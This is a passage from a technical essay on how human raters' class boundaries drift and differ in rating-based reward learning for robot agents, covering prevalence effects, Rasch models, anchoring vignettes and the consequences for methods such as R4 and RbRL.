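Kellen, Klauer and Singmann (2012), in *On the measurement of criterion noise in Signal Detection Theory*, reanalysed the data and ran a new experiment with a different method, which combined ratings with a task in which people ranked alternatives. They concluded that boundary noise was very small. *Where is the criterion noise in recognition?* (2013) objects that this method depends on ranking being free of bias.

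Cabrera and colleagues' own experiment suggests a possible reconciliation. Two observers looked for a faint pattern in visual noise and saw exactly the same images several times, so any change in an observer's answer had to come from inside the observer. A model with fixed boundaries was good enough for both observers when there were three response classes, but with five classes the model needed boundary noise for both.

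If that holds for clips, a longer scale has a hidden drawback, because each extra boundary is another level to remember. Benjamin and colleagues cite a similar result, in which people distinguished studied words from new ones best with two response options, less well with four, and worst with eight. The evidence from Cabrera and colleagues is thin, though, because they had only two observers, and another model with fixed boundaries and occasional lapses of attention fitted the data about as well.

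None of these experiments involved rating behaviour, so we can't infer from them how large the jitter is for robot clips. Jitter only increases the number of labels needed to establish the order of average ratings.

### What the rater has just seen

There is stronger evidence that a rater's boundaries shift with the mix of examples. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and judged whether each was blue. After 200 dots, blue ones became rarer for some students, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The other students saw a steady mix, and their judgements hardly changed.

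The effect persisted even when the researchers told people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, asked them to be consistent, and paid them for it. The same effect appeared with threatening faces and unethical research proposals. Making blue dots more common had the opposite effect, so that people called fewer of them blue.

As an agent learns, bad clips become rarer and good ones more common. By analogy, raters should start calling mediocre clips "bad" and become less willing to call clips "good". Both changes raise the boundaries, as in the example where "good" moved from 50 to 80. The amount of exposure is also realistic, because raters working at the pace of the RbRL study produce about 420 labels in half an hour.

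Telling people the right answers can reverse this shift. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as before. When told after each dot whether they had been right, they called fewer of them blue. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how rarely they are saying "blue" and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms. Reward learning usually resembles the case without feedback, because nobody knows the right label for a new clip.

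The shift may not be universal, since *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* notes findings that social context affects it.

### The range-frequency model

One explanation is much older. In Allen Parducci's range-frequency model of 1965, a judgement depends on where an item lies between the lowest and highest items in the context, and also on what share of the items it beats. With equal weight on the two parts, a clip that ranks $i$th from the bottom among $N$ clips gets

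$$J = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{G^*(\tau) - G_{\min}}{G_{\max} - G_{\min}} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{i-1}{N-1}$$

Suppose the rater divides $J$ into three equal classes. The table shows $J$ and the class for each of the four clips, first alone and then with three better-than-average clips added.

| Clip | Hidden return | Four clips alone | Plus clips worth 60, 65 and 68 | Plus clips worth 80, 90 and 100 |
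|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.00, class 0 | 0.00, class 0 | 0.00, class 0 |
| B | 40 | 0.37, class 1 | 0.28, class 0 | 0.21, class 0 |
| C | 55 | 0.68, class 2 | 0.52, class 1 | 0.39, class 1 |
| D | 70 | 1.00, class 2 | 1.00, class 2 | 0.56, class 1 |

In the middle case, the best and worst clips are the same as before, but B and C each drop a class because more clips are now better than they are. In the last case, the range also widens, and D drops a class too. The order within each column is always right. But if the rater labels C early in training and D after the better clips have appeared, C gets a 2 and D gets a 1.

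The range-frequency model seems to describe the colour experiments well. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two replications of the shift and finds that the model predicts both its size and how it develops over time. A rival account, in which people keep adjusting their boundaries, also predicts both.

Stewart, Brown and Chater go further in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*. In their model, people identify items such as tones by judging how each one differs from the previous ones, with no lasting memory of absolute levels. Such a rater would have no stable boundary to recover, and would give a mediocre clip a better label after a terrible clip than after an excellent one. But if the clips come in random order, each is equally likely to follow a terrible one, so this effect behaves like jitter.

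### Teaching an agent that is still learning

People who train an agent may also change their standards on purpose. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on certain squares. They told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. After every step, the worker gave feedback on a slider from −50 (strong punishment) to 50 (strong praise).

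The dog followed a script in which it behaved as described for two rounds, then always took the "alright" route in the third. That route avoided the forbidden squares but was longer than necessary. The researchers looked at the feedback for the third round's first step, a step that was identical for everyone.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
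| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen a dog behave badly gave mild praise for the same step that the other two groups punished. Feedback from those who had seen bad behaviour differed significantly from that of each of the other groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback reflects the *advantage* of an action, which compares it with what the agent currently does:

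$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows its current policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total if it follows $\pi$ from the start. Suppose three actions lead to totals of 20, 50 and 80. If the agent always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of 30 and deserves praise. Once the agent always takes the best action, the middle one has an advantage of −30. Regret doesn't depend on the agent's current policy.

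The experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. A dog that keeps behaving as before has an advantage of zero, yet workers with an "alright" dog clearly punished it. They may have been punishing the lack of improvement, or comparing the dog with the best route as well as with its past. The slider also labelled its points with treats, scolding and a mild electric shock, which encourages people to teach the dog. Someone who rates how good a clip is might keep a steadier standard.

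Moving standards aren't always a problem. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that rewarding each improvement gives the learner a direction to follow. Their algorithm, COACH, uses feedback to change the policy directly instead of fitting a reward function. Since it applies each signal to the policy the trainer has just watched, it doesn't matter that the same action would get a different signal next week. They used COACH to teach five behaviours to a physical robot, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends it to learning from raw images in Minecraft.

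R4 and RbRL, by contrast, fit one reward function to a growing store of labels, so a label from the first hour has to mean the same as one from the last. If a rater's feedback changed over time as MacGlashan and colleagues observed, the early and late labels would contradict each other.

### Checking with repeated clips

A designer can look for drift by showing some early clips again later and checking which way the labels change. Jitter should raise about as many labels as it lowers, while rising standards should mostly lower them. If 20 repeated clips change class and 17 of them go down, jitter alone would produce a split that lopsided only about 3 times in 1,000. An overall agreement score, like the one Kreutzer and colleagues calculated for repeated translations, doesn't distinguish jitter from drift because it ignores which way the labels changed.

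The repeated clips should include some near a boundary between ratings, because almost any rater would look consistent on clips of the robot falling over. Raters may also remember their first answer and repeat it, so the gap between viewings should be long and the clips should not be too distinctive.

Repeats can't show why a label changed. The rater may have a new boundary, or may now care more about smoothness than speed.

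### Keeping the boundaries steady

When the designers can collect all the clips first, the most reliable remedy is to shuffle them before rating. The rater's boundaries still move over time, but their positions no longer depend on clip quality, so the drift acts like jitter.

It isn't fully available when ratings arrive during training, because the later clips don't exist yet. The designers can still mix old clips into each new batch, which slows the change in context and provides repeats, but uses some labels on clips the rater has already judged. The range-frequency model also suggests a partial fix of showing excellent behaviour from the start, perhaps from a human demonstration. A rater who had seen all seven clips in the last column of the table before starting would put C and D in the same classes early and late.

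Asking raters to be consistent is unlikely to keep their boundaries fixed, since paying people to be consistent didn't work in Levari's experiments. Showing examples once at the start may not be enough either. In one of Lyu and colleagues' experiments, people saw examples of rounded and bumpy shapes before sorting others. The boundary still shifted when rounded shapes became rare, at least for people who had not already done the task with feedback.

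Reference clips that stay on screen seem more promising, since the rater can compare each new clip with them directly. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) describes an interface that shows four clips the user has already scored. Two have predicted returns close to the new clip's, and two show similar movements. Users can revise the old scores if their standards change. With about 300 scores, users trained a simulated robot arm to press a button.

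That test was small and had no version without references, so it can't show how much the references helped. Choosing references by predicted return may also bias the ratings. If the reward model wrongly predicts a mediocre return for a clip, the rater will see the clip alongside mediocre examples and may give it a similar score. A fixed set of references covering the whole range would avoid this.

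Feedback on accuracy could help raters learn a boundary, but only for clips whose correct class the designers have already decided. Raters may also overcorrect and start to miss bad clips if these are rare and the feedback shows that most of their mistakes are false alarms. The proportion of training clips in each class therefore matters as well as the answers.

R4 lets raters add a class at the top for clips better than any they had seen before, which removes one reason to raise the standard for "good". But this may not remove all of the drift. In the last column of the table, dividing $J$ into four classes instead of three puts D back in class 2, while C still drops from 2 to 1.

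If drift remains, a cautious option is to compare labels only within the same session. With 100 clips split into four sessions of 25, this leaves 1,200 of the 4,950 possible pairs, and none of them pairs clips from early and late sessions unless some clips appear in more than one session.

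## Do different raters draw the boundaries in the same places?

Comparing labels only within a session also avoids comparing different people's labels. But a designer with several raters usually wants to pool their labels, and then it matters that one person's "good" often starts at a different hidden return from another's. The lenient rater with boundaries at 15 and 50 and the strict one with boundaries at 50 and 80 are invented, but the painting experts' average scores differed by more than a point on a five-point scale.

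### The many-facet Rasch model

The standard tool for this problem in test theory is the many-facet Rasch model, which builds on the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It splits a rating into contributions from the thing rated, the rater and the scale. For clip $\tau$ and rater $j$, the log-odds of class $k$ against the class below it are

$$\log\frac{P(c_j(\tau)=k)}{P(c_j(\tau)=k-1)} = \frac{G^*(\tau) - \alpha_j - t_k}{s}$$

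Here $\alpha_j$ is the rater's severity, $t_k$ is a step threshold that all raters share, and $s$ is the noise scale. The two classes are equally likely when the clip's return equals $\alpha_j + t_k$, so that sum is the rater's boundary. Like RbRL's formula, this is an adjacent-category model. (If raters answer several questions about each clip, the formula also subtracts a difficulty for each question.)

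Suppose the noise scale is 10 and both raters see clip D, which is worth 70. The lenient rater's upper boundary is 50, so the log-odds of a 2 against a 1 are 2, which makes a 2 about seven times as likely as a 1. The strict rater's upper boundary is 80, so the log-odds are −1, which makes a 1 nearly three times as likely as a 2.

The formula lets a designer compare two raters without knowing how good the clips are. When both raters label the same clip, subtracting one rater's log-odds from the other's removes the clip's return and leaves the difference between the raters. Subtracting the log-odds for two clips labeled by one rater similarly removes that rater's severity and leaves the difference between the clips.

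### One severity or a full set of thresholds

A single severity value moves all of a rater's boundaries up or down together. This nearly fits the lenient and strict raters, because the strict rater's two boundaries are 35 and 30 points higher than the lenient rater's. With shared steps at 32.5 and 65, and severities of −16.25 for the lenient rater and 16.25 for the strict one, every estimated boundary is within 1.25 points of its true position.

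Correcting for severity doesn't work for raters who differ in how much of the scale they use. Suppose a cautious rater has boundaries at 10 and 90 and a decisive rater has them at 40 and 60. Both pairs of boundaries average 50, so the raters are equally severe. But the cautious rater gives clips worth 30 and 70 a 1 each, while the decisive rater gives them a 0 and a 2.

The alternative is to replace $\alpha_j + t_k$ with a separate threshold $b_{jk}$ for each rater at each step. This describes both pairs of raters exactly, but it needs more data. With 15 raters and five classes, there are 60 thresholds to estimate instead of 15 severities and 4 steps, and a threshold is hard to estimate if the rater rarely uses a class next to it. Separate thresholds can also accommodate raters with different numbers of classes, such as the volunteers in R4's study, whose labels the researchers never pooled.

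Both versions assume that all raters have the same reward function and are equally noisy. This assumption is stronger than Wang and Shah's, which lets each rater distort the scale in any increasing way, but with it a designer can estimate the distortion.

### Why raters need shared clips

The right-hand side of the formula depends only on the difference between a clip's return and a rater's boundary, so adding 15 points to both doesn't change it. If two raters never label the same clip, a lenient rater with average clips can therefore look exactly like an average rater with good clips.

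The lenient rater, for example, labels clips worth 20, 40, 55 and 70 as 1, 1, 2 and 2. A rater with boundaries at 30 and 65 would give the same labels to clips worth 35, 55, 70 and 85. Each clip is as far from each boundary as before, so mistakes are equally likely, and more labels of this kind wouldn't help tell the two cases apart.

This may have happened with the painting experts. Five experts judged each category of painting, so if the harshest and the most generous expert worked on different categories, part of the gap between their averages could come from differences between the paintings.

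Shared clips solve the problem. If both raters label the clip worth 55, the lenient one will usually give it a 2 and the other a 1, which shows that their boundaries differ. The model can compare Ana with Chloe even if they share no clips, as long as each shares some with Ben. But the error grows with each link between raters. If each link has an independent standard error of 3 points, a comparison across four links has a standard error of 6.

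Randomly assigning clips to raters is a partial substitute for having them rate the same clips. Suppose the clips' returns have a standard deviation of 20 and two raters each get 100 clips at random. The average returns of their batches will typically differ by only about 3 points. If their average ratings differ by much more than this would explain, the gap probably comes from the raters. This doesn't work if one person rates clips from early in training and another rates later ones.

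### Veterinarians who rate harm

*VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) estimated a full set of thresholds for each rater. Its aim was to check the answers that language models give to veterinary questions, weighting each claim by the harm it could do. Fifteen vets and veterinary students rated how much harm would result if a claim were wrong and a vet acted on it, from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct patient harm). They rated 4,068 claims, with three people rating each.

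The annotators had detailed instructions. A 4, for instance, meant that an error would lead to the wrong treatment, and every class came with worked examples. There was also a pilot round to qualify annotators. Even so, agreement was only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.467. (It was 0.623 on a simpler yes-or-no task, checking whether a source supported a claim.)

When Kartáč and colleagues fitted the model, the annotators' overall severities were similar, apart from one outlier, but their individual thresholds differed substantially. So these annotators differed more like the cautious and decisive raters than like the lenient and strict ones, and a model with only one severity per annotator would have missed much of the difference.

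The estimates for annotators were more precise than those for claims, because each annotator gave about 800 ratings on average, while each claim received only three. Reliability, the share of the variation in a set of estimates that is not estimation error, was 0.99 for annotators and 0.76 for claims.

One annotator had a pair of thresholds in the wrong order. Suppose a rater's boundary between 2 and 3 is at a return of 60, and the boundary between 3 and 4 is at 50. A 3 is more likely than a 2 only above 60, and more likely than a 4 only below 50, so it is never the most likely label. Disordered thresholds therefore suggest that the rater doesn't use one of the classes as a real step on the scale. They don't violate stochastic monotonicity, because a higher return still makes higher classes more likely.

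Kartáč and colleagues conclude that the annotators differed systematically rather than scoring inconsistently. They rely on two fit statistics that compare each annotator's surprising ratings with the number the model expects, and all the values were close to the expected 1. But Rasch models take their unit of measurement from the overall noise, so these statistics average about 1 even when everyone is erratic. The values therefore show only that no annotator was much more erratic than the others. Having annotators rate the same claims twice would be a better test of consistency.

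To combine the ratings, the researchers averaged each threshold over all the annotators and calculated the score that this composite annotator would be expected to give each claim. They rejected a plain average of the ratings because it treats annotators as interchangeable. The argument is sound, but without an independent measure of harm, we can't tell how much the adjustment improved the scores.

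### Language models on a human scale

Developers also use language models as raters, and these have their own boundaries. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared nine models with people on a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hate speech. The human raters answered ten questions about each comment, ranging from its general sentiment to whether it called for genocide.

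The researchers used human ratings to estimate the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each question. They held those values fixed while estimating the models' severities from 70 comments, each with more than 200 human ratings. Using the same comments for everyone avoids the problem of a lenient rater with average clips.

All nine models were less severe than the median person, which here means they called comments hateful more readily. Severity was −0.18 log-odds for GPT-5.4 and −0.76 for GPT-OSS 120B, so the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about 1.8 times as high for GPT-OSS as for GPT-5.4. In a larger set of 33 models, those with higher scores on a general capability index tended to be more severe, and so closer to people (correlation 0.52).

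The models' severity also depended on the question. When Sachdeva and Boudol let it vary, 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question differed significantly from the model's overall level. Every model was more willing than expected to apply the general label "hate speech", and most were less willing to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. For example, people and models agreed that one comment about disabled people was violent, but 75% of people and only one of the nine models also called it genocidal. The researchers suggest that models read the severe questions more literally.

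Severity also depended on the group a comment targeted. In a larger set of 5,990 comments, it shifted significantly for 82 of 126 model-group combinations. All nine models had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims, and most had a higher one for comments about gay people. Since people's ratings set the scale, these shifts could reflect bias in either the models or the people.

Four of the models also became significantly more severe when the genocide question came first and the sentiment question last. For GPT-OSS, the odds changed by a factor of 1.84, about as large as its original gap from GPT-5.4. A designer who estimates a rater's boundaries with one questionnaire can't assume they will stay the same with another.

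Sachdeva and Boudol also fitted a scale from the models' ratings alone, which put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale (a rank correlation of 0.92), but the thresholds for dehumanisation, violence and genocide were badly out of order. The models still agreed with each other well on the violence question, with an alpha of 0.758, so high agreement between raters doesn't show that they use every class as a separate step. People had similar trouble. To make the human ratings fit, the researchers had to merge answers on eight of the ten questions, and reduced the genocide question from five answers to two.

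The study covers one mostly English collection of comments and one response from each model per comment. Some of the models, such as GPT-5.4, already have successors, so the individual estimates will soon be out of date.

### Anchoring vignettes

It is harder to tell whether survey respondents draw the boundaries in the same places when they rate their own lives, because each person is rating something different. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, gave respondents something in common to rate by using anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people whom every respondent rates on the same scale as themselves.

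Researchers asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The answers ranged from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexican ones, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election and nothing similar had happened in China.

Respondents also rated the influence of five imaginary people who lacked clean drinking water. One supported an opposition candidate who was likely to win. Another, Moses, couldn't vote, thought nobody in government cared, and suffered in silence. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below Moses's.

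A statistical model with the same boundaries for everyone put China 0.67 units above Mexico (standard error 0.08). When King and colleagues used the vignettes to let the boundaries vary with country, age, sex and education, China came out 0.36 units below Mexico (standard error 0.09). Chinese respondents switched from "no say" to "little say" at a lower level of influence, and their other boundaries were lower too.

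A simpler correction needs no statistical model. The researchers replace each person's answer with its position relative to that person's vignette ratings, such as "below Moses" or "equal to Moses". The same can be done with clips. Suppose the lenient rater labels C, the strict rater labels D, and both label a reference clip worth 60. The lenient rater gives both C and the reference a 2, and the strict rater gives both D and the reference a 1. C and D now tie because each matches the reference, whereas the raw labels wrongly put C ahead. Further references can't show that D is better, because neither rater has a boundary between the two clips. A reference worth 90 would even put C ahead again, since both raters would give it a 2, which is equal to C's label but higher than D's. A clip of a robot falling over at once would be useless as a reference, since everyone would give it a 0.

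Vignettes require two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people use the same boundaries for the vignettes as for themselves. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone sees the same level in a given vignette, apart from random error.

King and colleagues checked the vignette method against an eye test in China and Slovakia, which showed that the Chinese respondents had worse eyesight. Respondents' own ratings of their eyesight were almost the same in both countries, but after the vignette correction, the Chinese ratings were clearly worse. This supports the direction of the correction but can't confirm its size, because the eye test and the corrected ratings are in different units.

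Vignette equivalence has failed in practice. When researchers tried describing a healthy person as someone who could run 20 km, some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would consider running so far must be peculiar, if not mentally ill, and would have rated this person as less healthy than someone who could run only 5 km.

Clips avoid some of these difficulties. A rater judges reference clips and ordinary clips in the same way, so response consistency is more plausible than when people judge themselves and strangers. Raters also have to imagine fewer details when they watch a video than when they read a paragraph.

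Equivalence can still fail if raters want different things. Suppose two raters call a clip "good" at the same weighted score, but one gives more weight to speed and the other to smoothness. If the reference clip is fast and jerky, the rater who values smoothness will give it a low label and look strict, so the correction will wrongly raise that person's other ratings. With a slow, smooth reference, the same person would look lenient. Using several different kinds of reference clip would reveal the problem, as the separate questions and target groups did for the language models.

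### Calibration questions

In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) replaced some of the vignettes with pictures. They asked people to use a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how dark a circle was, how curvy a line was, and how large a region on an invented map was. A circle is equally dark for everyone, so differences in the answers should mostly reflect how people use the slider.

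Their main sample was 3,358 online workers in the United States, who answered nine visual questions and nine vignettes. Benjamin and colleagues describe each person's use of the scale with two numbers, a shifter $\alpha$ and a stretcher $\beta$. Apart from random errors, if people on average would report $w$ for some situation, this person reports

$$r = \gamma + \alpha + \beta\,(w - \gamma)$$

where $\gamma$ is a central point, estimated at about 60. The shifter had a standard deviation of 7.9 points, and 95% of the stretchers fell between 0.4 and 1.6. With no shift, someone with a stretcher of 1.6 would report 76 for something that people on average rate at 70, while someone with a stretcher of 0.4 would report 64.

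The shifter resembles severity with its sign reversed. The stretcher describes the difference between the cautious and decisive raters, whose boundaries lie 40 and 10 points from the centre respectively. The largest stretcher in the range is also four times the smallest. Using two numbers per person is a compromise between a single severity and a full set of thresholds.

This method makes four assumptions:

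- **A shift and a stretch are enough.** One person's answers are a linear function of another's. This fitted the data fairly well.
- **Everyone sees the same thing.** This is plausible for a circle, though screens differ in brightness.
- **People use the scale in the same way for circles as for happiness.** This generalises response consistency.
- **The remaining errors are random.** In particular, they don't depend on how happy someone is.

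The third assumption holds only in part. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three fifths of the variation in scale use is common to all kinds of question, so a correction based on general scale use does not remove the rest. People's average answers about well-being correlated only 0.12 with their average answers to the visual questions, but 0.39 with their average answers to the vignettes. The correlation may be higher for vignettes because they capture more of the relevant scale use, or because people fill in the missing details from their own lives, as the economist Angus Deaton and others have warned.

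In The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), an interim evaluation of the work, Caspar Kaiser doubts that one question can satisfy both the second and third assumptions, because objective questions are more likely to look the same to everyone, while questions about well-being are more likely to elicit the relevant use of the scale. A reference clip is more likely to satisfy both, because it is a fixed stimulus of the same kind as the clips the designer cares about.

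Alberto Prati, the other evaluator, worries that a large survey may have room for only two or three extra questions. This is less of a problem for clips, since rating 20 reference clips would take about a minute and a half at the pace of RbRL's volunteers. But they would locate a boundary only roughly. Even if all 20 had known returns close to the boundary, a noise scale of 10 would leave a standard error of about 4.5 points. That is precise enough to tell the lenient rater from the strict one, but not to correct a difference of 5 points.

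Benjamin and colleagues had the same difficulty with individuals. Even with 18 questions, the standard error of a person's stretcher averaged 0.27, compared with a standard deviation of 0.38 across the estimates. They therefore advise against correcting each person's answers and correct group averages and correlations instead. Corrections also go out of date. In a follow-up about seven weeks later, nearly 90% of the variation in stretchers had persisted, but only about half of the variation in shifters had.

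To test the correction, the researchers asked people to rate their height from 0 to 100 and also to give it in feet and inches. If the two measures matched perfectly, the standardised relation between them would be 1. The correction raised it from 0.49 to 0.85 for height and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight. But the correction also removes the estimated effect of random errors, which probably accounts for much of the improvement. When the researchers corrected the variance of well-being answers, about four fifths of the change came from random errors and one fifth from scale use.

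Adjusting for differences in scale use hardly changed the estimated relation between life satisfaction and characteristics such as income and marriage, but it changed the results for anxiety more. This is because demographic groups used the scale similarly around 70, near the average for life satisfaction, but differently around 55, near the average for anxiety. Groups of raters might likewise agree on where "good" begins but disagree on where "neutral" begins.

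### Standardising scores or fitting thresholds

A simpler correction is to standardise each rater's scores to the same mean and spread, as Kreutzer and colleagues did. It needs no shared clips and no model, and it suits a study like theirs, where the raters judged the same pool of translations.

Standardising each rater's scores removes real differences between clips along with differences in how raters use the scale. Suppose two raters both score each clip at a tenth of its hidden return. The first sees early clips with returns of 20, 30 and 40, and scores them 2, 3 and 4. The second sees later clips with returns of 60, 70 and 80, and scores them 6, 7 and 8. Standardising turns both sets of scores into −1, 0 and 1. The early clip with a return of 40 now ranks above the later clip with a return of 60, although the raw scores ranked every clip correctly.

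Having both raters score some of the same clips would have prevented this mistake. Their scores on those clips would have matched, so a model with thresholds would have made no correction. Thresholds also don't require evenly spaced labels, whereas calculating a mean and standard deviation means treating the labels as numbers.

Standardising is still reasonable when each rater gets a large random sample from the same set of clips, especially if there are too few labels to estimate separate thresholds. When raters see clips from different stages of training, fitting thresholds to shared clips is much safer. If a rater has few labels near a threshold, the estimate of it will be noisy, and the designer can pull it towards the average for all raters.

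Before doing either, it's worth checking whether the raters put the shared clips in the same order. If one person repeatedly rates a fast clip above a smooth one and another repeatedly does the reverse, no set of boundaries on a single scale can fit both people's ratings, and the designer may need a separate reward model for each.

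## What inconsistent boundaries do to the learned reward

Pooling the raw labels takes less work than fitting thresholds or separate reward models, and the differences in class boundaries sometimes average out. That depends on whether the errors are related to the clips' quality, how much weight each wrong label gets in training, and whether the policy can exploit the resulting mistake in the reward.

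### Who labels which clip

Take the lenient rater, with boundaries at 15 and 50, and the strict rater, with boundaries at 50 and 80. Clips A, B, C and D are worth 20, 40, 55 and 70. Neither rater makes a mistake, yet the pooled labels can be right, wrong or useless, depending on who labels what:

| Who labels the clips | A | B | C | D | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters label all four (mean ratings) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Nothing reversed |
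| Strict: A, B. Lenient: C, D | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Nothing reversed |
| Lenient: A, B. Strict: C, D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | All four tied |
| Lenient: A, B, C. Strict: D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | C above D, and D tied with A |
| Lenient: A, C. Strict: B, D | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | A above B, and C above D |

The third row could easily happen if the lenient rater works early in training and the strict one takes over later. The labels would then show no improvement even though the agent had improved a great deal.

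In the fourth row, R4 can only compare C with one of the other three clips. It learns that C is the best but not whether D is better than A. A policy trained on this reward would probably produce behaviour like C's and get 55 when it could have got 70.

If a coin toss decides who labels each clip, 7 of the 16 possible assignments contain at least one reversal. Over many similar clips, these reversals cancel, because clips like C and clips like D get the same mean rating. They don't cancel if the assignment depends on quality. Suppose the strict rater labels 20% of the clips like C, which come early, and 80% of the clips like D, which come late. Clips like C then get a mean rating of 1.8, and clips like D get 1.2.

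### The mean rating as a target

R4's main guarantee assumes perfect labels, but Kharyal and colleagues also analyse what happens when labels are noisy. They suppose that a clip has a true class and that the rater's label is a random draw that depends on it. Write $\mu(\tau)$ for the mean label that clip $\tau$ would get. For a predicted rank $\hat R(\tau)$, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat R(\tau) - c(\tau))^2\right] = \left(\hat R(\tau) - \mu(\tau)\right)^2 + \text{Var}(c(\tau))$$

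The model can't reduce the variance of the ratings, so it can only lower the error by bringing a clip's rank closer to its mean rating. In the earlier example of the lenient rater with logistic noise, clip B got a 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 7.6%, 65.5% and 26.9%. These ratings have a mean of 1.19 and a variance of 0.31. Ranking the clip 1 gives an average squared error of 0.35, and ranking it 2 gives 0.96.

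Kharyal and colleagues conclude that R4 still learns the right order, even if individual labels are often wrong, as long as clips from a higher true class have a higher mean rating. Independent jitter in the boundaries never reverses the order of these means, but boundaries that shift with the agent's progress can.

The first of the argument's two gaps is that the ranks in a draw must be 0, 1, 2 and so on, each used once, while mean ratings don't have this restriction. With the same rater and noise, clips A, B and C have mean ratings of about 0.67, 1.19 and 1.60, and no reward function can give them ranks equal to those means. This is harmless for a fixed set of clips, because assigning the ranks 0, 1 and 2 in the order of the means gives the lowest expected squared error of any assignment.

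The other gap is more serious. R4 draws one clip from each *observed* class, so a clip's label affects how often it is used in training. Kharyal and colleagues say they ignore this source of randomness.

In the earlier example, the flashy, clumsy clip gets a 0 half the time and a 2 half the time, while the slightly better steady clip gets a 1 nine times out of ten and a 2 otherwise. Their mean labels are 1.0 and 1.1, which puts them in the right order. But if a dataset has many clips of both kinds, and classes 0, 1 and 2 contain 50, 40 and 10 clips, a flashy clip labelled 2 turns up in one draw out of 10 and a flashy clip labelled 0 in only one out of 50. Over the draws in which they appear, the flashy clips then have an average label of 1.67 and the steady ones 1.31, so R4 would tend to rank the flashy clips higher.

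When the classes are equally large, the extra weighting disappears and the order again depends only on the means. The problem also can't arise, on average, if, for every pair of classes, better clips always have higher odds of being placed in the upper class, as they do in both the logistic model and RbRL's formula. So R4 is safe against ordinary boundary noise, but a rising mean isn't sufficient in general.

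Most clips get only one label, so the reward model has to average labels across similar clips. This works only if the model can't memorise each label separately.

### R4's noise experiment

Kharyal and colleagues tested noisy labels on Inverted Double Pendulum, a pole-balancing task. They chose it because R4 and RbRL had reached similar final returns on it with perfect labels. A simulated rater sorted clips into four classes. They then picked a share of the clips at random and moved each one up or down by one class with equal probability.

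R4 performed worse as the noise increased, but with 80% of the labels selected for a change, it still did about as well as RbRL did with 10%. This result comes from a single task.

However, the noise distorts mean ratings less than "80%" suggests. A clip from class 1 or 2 is as likely to move up as down, so its mean rating doesn't change. The means for the end classes depend on what the program does with a clip that has no class to move into. At 80% noise, the four means are 0.4, 1, 2 and 2.6 if the clip keeps its label, or 0.8, 1, 2 and 2.2 if it moves to its only neighbour. Either way, they stay in the right order at every noise level below 100%.

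Even single labels order clips correctly more often than incorrectly. At 80% noise, a clip from class 2 gets a higher label than a clip from class 1 68% of the time, the same label 16% of the time, and a lower label 16% of the time. A clip from the top class never gets a lower label than a clip from the bottom class.

The dataset also started with classes of equal size, which removes the weighting problem. The reward model for this task had one hidden layer of 10 units, which probably limited its ability to memorise individual errors. The experiment is a good test of random mistakes under favourable conditions, but it doesn't test boundaries that vary between clips, between raters or over time.

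A moving boundary can do more damage while changing fewer labels. Suppose half the clips come early, with returns spread evenly from 20 to 70, and half come late, with returns spread evenly from 40 to 90. The rater calls early clips "good" above 50 and late clips "good" above 80. Compared with a steady boundary at 50, this changes only 30% of the labels, all for late clips with returns between 50 and 80. But every early clip with a return above 50 is now rated higher than all of those late clips, even though the late clip has the higher return in two thirds of these pairs.

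### The weight of a small class

The participants in R4's human study used their classes very unevenly, and some put only one clip in a class. When each draw takes one clip from every class, that clip appears in all 64 draws of every update.

Suppose 100 clips fall into classes of 60, 30, 9 and 1. In each update, a clip in the largest class appears in about one draw, while the single clip in the top class appears in all 64. Each draw of four clips contains six pairs, three of which include the top clip, so that clip is in half of all the comparisons R4 makes. If a designer turned the ratings into comparisons and counted every pair of clips from different classes once, the top clip would be in 99 of 2,709 pairs, or about 4%.

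If that clip's label is wrong, every draw teaches the model that a mediocre clip is the best. Random mistakes also make up a larger share of the labels in rare classes than in common ones. Suppose only one of the 100 clips belongs in the top class, and each of the others has a 2% chance of being put there by mistake. The top class will then contain about two mistakes on average, and at most one correct label. A designer can limit the damage with little extra work by having someone re-rate the clips in very small classes, or by merging a small class with its neighbour.

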